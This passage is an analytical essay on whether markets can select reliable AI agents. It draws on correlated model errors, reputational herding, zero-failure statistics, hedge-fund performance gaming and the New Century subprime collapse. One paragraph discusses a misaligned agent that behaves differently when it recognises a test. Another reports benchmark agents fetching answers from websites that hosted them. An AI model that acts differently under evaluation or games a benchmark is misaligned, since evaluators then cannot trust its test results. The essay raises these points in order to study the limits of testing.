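Other models of shared disasters suggest that restraint is possible but hard to achieve alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that both permanently lose their profits if either causes a disaster. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of what current safety measures can handle, and race if it is far ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers as they progress from AI that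 automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, this takes 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

Gan also finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. Choi and colleagues likewise suggest public support for open models to reduce first-mover advantages. But firms that build on the same published work are also more likely to share its faults, which is a problem for market selection.

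### One base model behind many agents

Much of this sharing already happens through base models, the large general-purpose models on which developers and deployers build their agents. Suppose both pension firms use agents built on the same base model, which tends to misread the rule on career breaks. Each firm writes its own instructions, connects the agent to its own records and gives it a different name, but these changes don't necessarily remove the fault. Members with the same unusual work history could get the same wrong pension from either firm.

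The careful firm still has an advantage, because its staff recalculate a sample of records by hand. A shared fault causes both firms to fail only if it gets past the safeguards at each. But a sample will often miss a rare error, and a second AI model used for checking can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones.

Market selection may not filter out unreliable AI agents if rivals fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. On a second set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models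 from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures.

This last result weakens the optimistic case for market selection. If customers pick the most accurate models, competition may leave a market in which nearly every supplier makes the same remaining mistakes. There would be fewer mistakes in total, but changing supplier would do less to avoid them.

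Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If twenty firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors, but the result shows that twenty firms deciding separately can still reject many of the same people.

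More recent work supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures are less certain because some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data. Likely causes of the correlation include overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a common basic architecture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is.

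*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that "too much" agreement has no fixed meaning. How much one finds depends heavily on how often one would expect independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one includes. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, for example, rather than because they share a defect. This distinction matters to anyone trying to explain the errors, but less to a pension client, who has no better supplier to turn to if every agent gets the same badly written rule wrong.

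Agents that hand work to one another can spread a fault further. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry in *Intelligent AI Delegation* about long chains in which each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then pass down the chain unquestioned. A pension firm that chose an unusual base model might still depend on a common one if a subcontractor's agent runs on it.

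Deployers have reasons to accept these risks. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgments would.

### Why failing in company is safer

Managers' concern for their own careers can push in the same direction. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. Lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, explain why. Nobody can observe a manager's ability directly, but able managers tend to agree because they all see part of the same truth, while poor managers see unrelated noise. Agreement therefore looks like a sign of ability. And since any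 investment can fail through bad luck, a manager who fails along with the others is blamed less than one who fails alone.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that herding in this model does not usually require able managers' information to be correlated. If they are right, the problem is more general than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

Suppose a manager at the second pension firm runs trials that suggest a popular agent mishandles old records. If she refuses to use it, her firm has higher costs than its rivals from the first year, and she can't show any benefit until the errors surface. If she adopts it and it fails fifteen years later, every other firm will have made the same mistake, and she will probably have changed jobs by then. A long lag makes copying more attractive because her employers have to judge her before the outcome is known.

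Governments can also make joint failure more likely by rescuing firms when many fail at once. Acharya and Yorulmazer explain why in *Too many to fail*, using a model of banks. When a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them. When many fail, the regulator's best option at that point is to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this, especially small ones, have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors. The regulator would do better to rule out such rescues in advance, but has trouble keeping that promise once the banks fail.

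*Cash in the market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* describes how, without a rescue, each additional failure puts more assets up for sale and leaves fewer solvent banks with money to buy them. Prices fall until the assets may go to outsiders who have cash but cannot run them well. A careful firm that survived when its rivals failed could buy assets at these low prices, but a rescue takes away much of that reward.

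There is some evidence that governments behave like this. In *Too Many to Fail*, Brown and Dinç followed the largest banks in 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. The rate was 15% to 40% higher when a country's other banks were fairly healthy than when they were fairly weak. The finding is about delay in closing failing banks rather than bailouts, but delay weakens selection in a similar way because bad banks stay open longer.

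Governments might not treat every deployer of AI agents like a bank, because banks hold deposits and run the payment system. They would probably not help a hundred failed advertising agencies. But if most of a country's pension administrators failed in the same year, the government would be very unlikely to leave members waiting for new firms to enter the market.

### Learning from the first failure

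Shared risk also has an advantage, which Choi and colleagues' model quantifies. If two technologies have the same fault, both firms can learn of it from the first failure. If each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe and a test catches 70% of faults, a firm whose technology passes should put the risk at 7%. If its rival's technology then fails, the estimate rises to 31% with a correlation of 0.5, to 61% with a correlation of 0.8, and to 100% if the technologies share all their risks. If the risks are unrelated, the estimate stays at 7%, and the firm learns of any remaining faults only when its own technology fails.

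At a failure cost of $450 million, deploying for one period is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 18%, so the warning is enough to keep the firm out in all three correlated cases. A common base model can also make the fix cheaper, since its developer may be able to correct the fault once for every deployer. An industry with ten unrelated faults, by contrast, might need ten separate disasters to find them all.

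This is a good argument for tolerating some similarity, but it describes repair rather than selection. The careless firms fix the fault and stay in business, keeping whatever habits let it through. Customers may not mind, as long as the next fault also comes with an early warning.

The firms also have to understand the warning, which Takata failed to do for a decade after its first rupture. The lag matters even when the cause is obvious. Suppose that ten pension firms adopt the same faulty model, one firm each year. If the error shows after a year, at most two firms have used the model, and the other eight can avoid it. If it shows after fifteen years, all ten have used it. They might fix the model in an afternoon, but each would have six to fifteen years of pension records to recalculate.

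## What a record without failures proves

An employer that wants to avoid the careless pension firm has to identify it before any underpaid pensions come to light. It can ask each firm for its track record, but both can probably show a good one, such as 30,000 member records processed over three years without a known error. The third premise behind market selection is that buyers can tell good agents from bad. Whether they can depends on how much evidence such a track record provides and what else they can check.

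### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same chance *p* of failing, and the result of one task doesn't affect another. An agent then has a (1 − p)ⁿ probability of completing *n* tasks without a failure. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, which gives the rule of three: after *n* tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3%.

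About 300 clean tasks are enough to rule out a failure chance of 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, sets aside a few hundred runs per test condition for this reason. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. Even at that rate, a pension scheme with 200,000 members would have 20 wrong pensions.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so it is a poor way to compare two firms. If the careless firm's lower price wins it more clients and it processes 60,000 records, its limit is 1 in 20,000, while the careful firm, with 20,000 records, has a limit of about 1 in 6,700. The careless firm looks three times safer only because it has processed more records. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against the related mistake of using this pessimistic limit for one option and an ordinary estimate for another.

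A buyer can judge a clean record better by adding what it knows from other sources. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend this for events that have not yet been observed, because different "neutral" starting assumptions can then give conflicting answers. If two firms' histories look identical but an employer knows that one firm recalculates a sample of its records by hand, the employer should count this in that firm's favor.

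### Tasks that are too recent to count

With a two-year lag, nobody yet knows whether a task from last month succeeded, so *n* should include only mature tasks, meaning those older than the lag.

When use is growing fast, most tasks are recent. If an agent's cumulative use doubles every six months, it has doubled four times in the past two years, and only one task in sixteen is mature. To have 30,000 mature tasks, the agent must have performed about 480,000. The growth rate makes a large difference:

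| Cumulative use doubles every | Share of tasks more than two years old | Tasks performed by the time 30,000 are mature |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 in 256 | 7.7 million |
| Six months | 1 in 16 | 480,000 |
| Year | 1 in 4 | 120,000 |
| Two years | 1 in 2 | 60,000 |

A vendor in the second row could advertise 480,000 tasks without a known failure. A buyer who applied the rule of three to that number would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 160,000, when the evidence supports only 1 in 10,000.

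This calculation is too harsh if the lag varies. Some pension members retire next month, so a few errors would surface early. If failures surfaced at random times, after two years on average, about 27% would already have surfaced in the second row, and about 113,000 clean tasks would be enough. There were also early warnings about Takata's inflators, the first about three years after production began. Buyers benefit from such warnings only if somebody understands and reports them.

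Updates make a record without failures even weaker evidence of reliability. If the developer replaces the underlying model every six months, the version on sale never has a record going back two years. No AI agent on the market has a record long enough to reveal errors that take fifteen years to surface.

### Firms that have been lucky so far

A buyer usually sees the records of firms that are still in business. Suppose 1,000 careless firms start out and 10% of the survivors fail each year. After five years about 590 are left, each with a flawless record. Anyone who interviewed them could conclude that skipping the safeguards is harmless. Counting the 410 failures would correct this survivorship bias, but a buyer has to go looking for firms that have closed.

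Suppose 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 careless ones start at the same time. No careful firm fails, but 10% of the remaining careless firms fail each year. After five years, 590 careless firms still have flawless records, so the chance that a randomly chosen flawless firm is careful has risen from 50% to 63%. It reaches 95% after 28 years. If a lag delays the first failures by five years, the chance is still 50% after five years and takes 33 years to reach 95%.

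Choosing a popular supplier can be worse than choosing at random. With the growth rates used earlier, 30% a year for surviving careless firms and 10% for careful ones, the careless firms have 58% of the business after five years. If an employer asks other employers which firm with no recorded failures they use, they are more likely to name a careless firm than a careful one.

### A hedge fund that sells insurance

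The careless firm described above got its good record by luck. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) showed how a fund manager with no skill can produce one on purpose. Their imagined manager, Oz, raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10 percentage points. Each year he charges 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above what the bonds return.

Oz sells contracts, much like insurance, that each pay $1 million if some event occurs within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The event has a 10% chance, so each contract sells for $100,000. Oz puts his investors' $100 million and the proceeds into government bonds that yield 4%, which lets him cover about 111 contracts. In nine years out of ten the event does not occur, and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. When it does occur, he pays out $111 million, and his investors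 have about $4.5 million left.

Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a bad year. His expected fees over those five years, allowing for the chance of a crash, are more than $19 million. If the fund crashes, he can start another under a new name.

The general result rests on a fact about fair bets. A gambler who wants to turn $100 into $103, and is willing to lose everything otherwise, can do it with a probability of 100/103. Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can likewise imitate any series of above-benchmark returns. If the skilled manager multiplies the benchmark return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, the imitator succeeds with probability

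1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

over *T* years. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years has a 74% chance of success, and for twenty years 55%. If the fee contract never charges the manager a penalty, the imitator's expected fees are also at least as high, relative to the fund's expected gross return, as those of someone who delivers the same returns with certainty.

Daily reports would not help investors, because a longer series of smaller bets has the same overall chance of success. Similarly, when an agent vendor's dashboard shows a green light for every hour of operation, the more frequent reports add no evidence about a risk that hasn't yet materialized.

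Foster and Young found in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that postponing the bonuses of a manager like Oz, or taking them back after losses, does not end this kind of gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone. Contracts meant to deter hidden tail risk (a small chance of a very large loss) must therefore use information besides past returns.

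### Opening the black box

Like Oz's fund, the careless pension firm earns a little extra each year by accepting a small chance of ruin. It need not be dishonest. Foster and Young point out that managers who wrongly believe in their own skill do investors the same harm as con artists.

But the pension firm can't set its odds of a clean record precisely, as Oz can by buying fairly priced bets in a liquid market. The firm doesn't know its odds, and skipping checks may save it far more or far less than the expected cost of the errors. The theorem about imitation therefore doesn't apply to the firm.

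The bigger difference is that buyers can test an agent. Foster and Young compare hedge funds to cars whose engines are locked in a black box, so that anyone can build one that runs well for a while and then breaks down. An investor can't replay last year to see how a fund would have done in a crash, but an employer can give a pension agent 1,000 old cases overnight and compare its answers with what retired members were properly owed. The theorem's bleak conclusion about past returns doesn't apply to a buyer who can do this.

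Checking also shortens the lag. A pension is wrong on the day the agent miscalculates it, although the member may not notice for fifteen years. If somebody recalculates a record by hand and finds it correct, that task is mature immediately. At $20 per record, 30,000 recalculations would cost $600,000. A small employer wouldn't pay this, but a vendor could spread the cost over many clients, or an independent tester could do the work once for all of them.

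### Measuring reliability directly

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much we can learn from such tests. They used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to define twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, since a deployer can at least work around an agent that always fails the same tasks. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions and costs across attempts.

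Robustness is the agent's accuracy in altered conditions divided by its accuracy in normal ones, capped at 1. The alterations include failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and an agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

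The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions, and the researchers also wrote five rewordings of every task.

Over those two years, accuracy rose a lot and reliability only a little. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which range from 17% to 80% for accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability. One agent with 28% accuracy and another with 47% have the same reliability, 0.76. Most agents coped well with failed tools but worse with reworded instructions. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. If a deployer let this agent decide which cases to pass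 to a human, the selection would be almost random. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer service tasks, which is a concern for using agents in pensions.

The final version of the study corrected the consistency formula, which had given a zero to any task with mixed results. It also added newer models, and the general trend held. On the GAIA tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

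This is good evidence for part of the third premise. University researchers measured differences between agents without waiting for anyone to be harmed, and a large buyer could do something similar with its own cases. Accuracy, which vendors are most likely to advertise, would have been a poor substitute for these measurements.

Such tests are much too small to rule out rare failures, though. Five attempts at 165 tasks make 825 runs. Even if all of them were independent and none failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.4%, and five attempts at the same task are hardly independent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Confirming the upper figure would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. They acknowledge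 that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if its trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the one before.

A deployer can guard against kinds of failure it has already seen, so the remaining risk is a kind nobody has seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this risk. If ten kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 5,000 runs, the chance that the next run will produce a new kind is roughly 10 in 5,000. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turned this idea into an upper limit on that chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary limit assumes a test of fixed length, so it is misleading if the developer keeps testing until the number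 looks good.

Li and colleagues' method works only if a person or program can recognize a failure from the agent's output. Someone with the scheme's rules can do this for a pension calculation, but perhaps nobody can for a thirty-year investment plan.

### When tests and real work differ

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent and that future tasks will resemble past ones. A brittle agent can break both assumptions. Suppose it processes 30,000 records without error under one set of tax rules, and then the rules change. Every record it handles afterward may be wrong for the same reason, with no sign of the problem in the first 30,000.

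Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how a hidden common cause can mislead a tester. They consider tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose it succeeds at each of two steps 1% of the time. Testing the steps separately cannot show whether these successes are independent. If they are, the agent's chance of completing both steps, with one attempt at each, is 1 in 10,000. But if one hidden condition decides whether all its attempts succeed, it completes both 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

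What the test results prove also depends on what the agent will be able to do after deployment. In another of their examples, an agent fails ten times at each of four steps. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, those forty results support an upper limit of 1% on its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support that limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, and the test provides no evidence for this.

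A misaligned agent could systematically violate this last assumption if it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Its test runs would then all share a hidden cause, so 30,000 clean runs would be closer to one observation than to 30,000. A buyer who thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is like this has no reason to lower that figure after clean tests. High scores for consistency and robustness don't help either, because an agent can have them and still pursue the wrong goals, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

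Tests can be easy to recognize even when their designers don't intend it. When Rabanser and colleagues audited their own set-up, they found that some folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. In many cases, agents had gone straight to websites that hosted the answers. This shows that a test can differ from real work in ways its designers overlook, though it doesn't show that the agents were misaligned.

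Checking finished work is a partial remedy. If the careful pension firm picks records at random after the agent has processed them, the agent can't single out the ones a person will recalculate. The sample then represents the agent's real work, including any misbehavior that recalculation can expose, but not conditions that haven't occurred yet.

### A market for lemons

Buyers who can't tell good agents from bad face a problem that George Akerlof analyzed in 1970 with the example of used cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon". Buyers offer a price for an average car. Owners of good cars find it too low and withdraw, so average quality drops and buyers lower their offers.

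*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to agents that hire other agents. Under current protocols, an agent can publish a list of its skills, but the list has no field for how often each skill works. A good agent and a bad one can therefore publish the same list.

In Mittal's model, a reliable provider completes 92% of tasks correctly and an unreliable one 55%. If half the providers are reliable and nobody can verify anything, callers expect 73.5% from every provider and pay accordingly. A provider that spends money to become reliable is still paid the average price, so it never recovers even a small investment. Nobody invests, and the whole market ends up at 55%. Reliable providers may leave before that if they have better uses for their time. Delegation between agents makes the damage worse, since a chain of five agents that are each right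 55% of the time would be right only about 5% of the time.

Economists know three remedies: providers can offer evidence that is costly to fake, callers can set tasks whose answers they already know, and the market can keep a record of past results. Mittal shows that reliable providers can separate themselves if keeping up a false claim costs more than it brings in. In a simulation where that cost was one and a half times the gain, 58% of providers invested in reliability and callers got close to 92%. Without verification, investment fell almost to zero within a few rounds. Mittal chose all these parameters and has no data from a live market, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

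The assumption that nobody can verify anything is clearly too pessimistic for common failures. A one-day trial would expose an agent that gets 45% of its tasks wrong. Shahidi and colleagues also seem right to expect that buyers will pay for information about agents. Where old cases with known outcomes exist, as they do for pensions, buyers can test agents on the hard ones.

These remedies for rare failures are weaker when the failures take a long time to appear. A vendor has less to lose from a false claim if exposure is years away. At a discount rate of 8%, a careless vendor that would lose $10 million of business in fifteen years faces a loss worth only $3.2 million today. Past evidence about an agent also becomes less useful if the developer can change the model without changing the advertisement, so Mittal proposes that each new version should cancel the old evidence and require new tests.

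The market will probably be only partly a market for lemons. A week of testing shows which agents handle reworded instructions well, so buyers can reward them. It is harder to reward an agent whose error rate is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 if the errors take years to surface. Vendors therefore have good reason to spend on the qualities that show up in a trial, but much less reason to spend on others.

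A buyer that wants to know about what the record doesn't cover has to inspect the vendor's safeguards, ask for its hand-checked samples and perhaps pay for an independent test. These checks cost money up front, and an employer choosing a pension administrator will pay for them more readily if it must cover any shortfall itself than if retired members bear the loss.

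## Mortgage securitization: selling the risk before the losses appear

Even an employer that must cover any pension shortfall would have less reason to check its supplier if it could pass that duty to someone else before the errors surfaced. The fourth premise behind market selection is that the firm that causes a loss bears it, but a long lag gives that firm time to sell the risk. American mortgage lenders did this on a huge scale before 2007.

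### How a home loan reached an investor

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record, usually at a higher interest rate. Subprime lending in the United States grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007). Lenders sold most of these loans for securitization, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The securitized share rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

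New Century Financial, a California lender founded in 1996, grew even faster than the market, from $2 billion of loans made or bought in 1997 to $56 billion in 2005. *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (Frankel, 2009) follows the firm's loans from borrower to investor, using a report that Michael Missal, a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, wrote after the firm failed.

Suppose a couple near Los Angeles wanted to borrow $300,000 for a house. An independent mortgage broker found them, helped them fill in the application and sent it to New Century, which had approved nearly 50,000 such brokers by the end of 2005. New Century approved the loan and funded it with money borrowed from a "warehouse" lender, with the mortgage as security. It then sold the loan, along with many others, to an investment bank for slightly more than its face value. The bank moved the loans into a separate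 legal entity, which issued securities with different levels of risk. Rating agencies graded the securities, and investors around the world bought them.

The broker and New Century collected their money at closing or when the loan was sold, whether or not the couple later kept up the payments. Ashcraft and Schuermann identified seven information problems between the parties to such a deal, using a pool of New Century loans from 2006 as their example. Frankel complains that their list of parties omits the brokers, who had the best chance to find out whether a borrower's stated income was true.

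New Century kept some of the risk. Before a sale was complete, the buyer could inspect the loans and reject any that broke the agreed rules. After the sale, New Century had to buy back a loan if the borrower missed an early payment, typically in the first month or two, or if New Century had given false information about the loan. If the couple paid for a year and then stopped, the loss fell on the investors unless someone could show that New Century had broken its promises.

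Rising house prices made such late defaults rare for a while, because borrowers who couldn't pay could sell the house, repay the loan and perhaps keep some cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report, says that house prices began to fall dramatically in 2006 and defaults began to rise sharply in 2007. A bad loan from 2003 could therefore look like a good one for three years or more.

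### What a careful lender could have earned

Frankel reproduces an analyst's rough figures for the economics of subprime lending, per $100 of loans:

| | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $102.50 | $98.50 |
| Cost, including the money lent | $101.50 | $102.00 |
| Cost of early defaults | $0.20 | $2.10 |
| Profit or loss | $0.80 profit | $5.60 loss |

On the couple's $300,000 loan, the lender would have made $2,400 in early 2006, after setting aside $600 for early defaults. Suppose a careful lender could have prevented every early default by spending $1,000 more per loan on checking incomes and house valuations. It would have made $400 less on each loan, unless buyers paid more for its loans. A year later, early defaults cost $6,300 per loan, so the same checks would have saved $5,300 per loan after their cost.

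Buyers had trouble rewarding careful lenders even if they wanted to. Frankel cites a study by SEC staff which found that, until December 2006, the rating agencies did not adjust their ratings for how well each lender's past loans had performed. Lenders' records differed a lot, but the prices of their loans differed less than they would have if the ratings had reflected those records. As long as the housing market was strong, investors were also indifferent to "exception" loans, which New Century approved even though they broke its own rules. These loans made up at least 10% of its lending by value in each year from 2004.

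Two of New Century's products show how strongly prices guided its behavior. Interest-only loans, on which borrowers at first repay no principal, rose from 3% of its lending in December 2003 to 38% in June 2005. When managers concluded that these loans were narrowing the firm's profit margin, they changed the lending rules and staff pay, and the share fell to 22% in the last quarter of 2005. The managers also knew that stated-income loans, for which borrowers gave their income with little proof, had much higher rates of missed payments. But buyers did not lower their price to reflect this, and the managers apparently did nothing to curb the loans, which reached 47% of lending in December 2006.

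New Century could change course within months when the market made it pay for a problem, but it did not address the problem whose cost would fall mainly on others.

Stricter lenders were probably at a disadvantage during the boom, since an independent broker could take a rejected application to a more lenient lender. New Century's history doesn't show how much business they lost. Caution also gave them little protection later. Frankel found that when buyers finally began to inspect loans more thoroughly, they did so across the market instead of singling out the worst lenders. A careful lender's loans would have passed more of these inspections, but its good record didn't spare it from the general loss of confidence.

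### The dispute over a credit score of 620

It is hard to prove that lenders took less care because they could sell their loans. Lenders might have sold their riskier loans and kept the safer ones, for example. The sold loans would then default more often even if lenders had checked every loan equally well.

Keys and colleagues compared borrowers who were almost identical, except that investors were more willing to buy some of their loans than others. They used the FICO credit score, which ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee much of America's mortgage debt, had warned lenders about borrowers with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted this cutoff as a rule of thumb. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly safer than one with 619, but a lender could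 sell the first borrower's loan more easily and so had less reason to check that borrower's circumstances.

The study covered more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, more than twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more. On average, about 5% of these loans defaulted within two years, and the rate was 10% to 25% higher just above the cutoff than just below it, a difference of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans with full documentation had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults. This fits the idea that selling loans mainly weakened lenders' incentive to learn things about borrowers that were not in the file.

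Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explained the cutoff at 620 differently. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to examine applicants with low scores more carefully, and lenders built the rule into their software. Lenders would then check applicants above 620 less carefully even if those loans were no easier to sell. Keys and colleagues' main data covered only securitized loans, so they couldn't show that the securitized share jumped at 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's data, which included loans that lenders had kept, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not.

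Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this sort of explanation by studying laws against predatory lending in New Jersey and Georgia, which they believed had temporarily made securitization harder. The difference at the cutoff shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned after their repeal. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also aimed to reduce defaults directly, and found no effect on the share of loans that lenders sold.

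Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private firms would buy, which could hide a jump in the private market. But Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in sales among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. A companion paper explains these answers at length (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011).

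Keys, Seru and Vig published their reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, in 2012. Using data on both securitized and bank-held loans, they again found weaker checks on subprime loans with little documentation. They linked the weaker checks to the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. In *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), Bubb and Kaufman still held that the cutoffs can't reveal the effect of securitization.

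Bubb and Kaufman have the better case about the cutoff itself, because loan sales can't explain a change in defaults where sales don't change. They also point out that lenders securitized 65% of new mortgages in 1993, almost as much as the 68% in 2006, so selling loans doesn't inevitably ruin their quality. Their explanation also offers some support for market discipline. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed loans against default, so they had reason to write rules for lenders and enforce them through contracts, software and monitoring. A large buyer can make its suppliers more careful if it expects to bear the losses, though this did not save Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the government took control of both in September 2008.

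### Loans that got worse while prices rose

Other evidence of declining loan quality doesn't depend on the cutoff. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, found that subprime loans had been getting worse for years before the crisis, and that rising house prices had hidden the decline. Frankel reports that they also found that interest rates on subprime loans became more sensitive from 2001 to 2006 to how much borrowers owed relative to the value of their homes. Lenders as a group apparently had some idea that these loans were getting riskier.

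Some of the information investors received was false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that the sale documents for 7% to 14% of loans misstated the borrower's housing equity, the part of a home's value that the owner doesn't owe to lenders. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. The false information probably entered late in the chain, after the borrower had dealt with the broker. It affected securities from all the reputable firms in the study, so an investor who avoided obscure sellers would still have bought misdescribed loans.

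*Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Real Estate Research blog responding to an earlier version of this study, argued that the deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. If so, investors would have bought the loans even with better paperwork, and the sellers would look less like the main culprits. But it would also mean that the investors, who were about to bear the losses, were not policing the lenders.

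### How New Century ran out of money

The market did eventually punish New Century, mostly through its promise to buy back loans. The share of loans it repurchased rose from 0.34% in 2004 to 0.63% in 2005 and 1.35% in 2006. Even these small percentages were costly, because New Century had to pay full price for each loan and could resell it only at a discount. Frankel cites an estimated discount of about 20% for a rejected loan whose borrower was still paying, and far more for some loans in default.

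Buyers were also rejecting more loans before completing a purchase. During the housing boom, New Century had got them to accept a limit on rejections. In 2006 buyers began to read the house valuation for every loan instead of checking a small sample, and the rejection rate rose from 6.9% in January to almost 15% in December.

New Century had little money to absorb these costs. To reduce its taxes, it had adopted a legal form in 2004 that required it to pay most of its income to shareholders. It kept raising its dividend and buying back shares while it repurchased bad loans, and its liquid assets fell from $987 million at the end of 2004 to $457 million in September 2006. According to The D&O Diary (2008), a blog on directors' liability, Missal found that the firm reported a profit of $63.5 million for the third quarter of 2006 when it should have reported a loss. National Mortgage News reported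 that New Century's auditor, KPMG, had let the firm shrink its reserve for repurchases while repurchase claims were rising sharply. KPMG strongly disagreed with Missal's report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

On February 7, 2007, New Century announced that it would correct its accounts. Its warehouse lenders demanded more security for their loans and then stopped lending, and New Century filed for bankruptcy on April 2. Creditors claimed $35.1 billion. Five other subprime lenders, including Ownit Mortgage Solutions and ResMae Mortgage, went bankrupt within the same five-month period.

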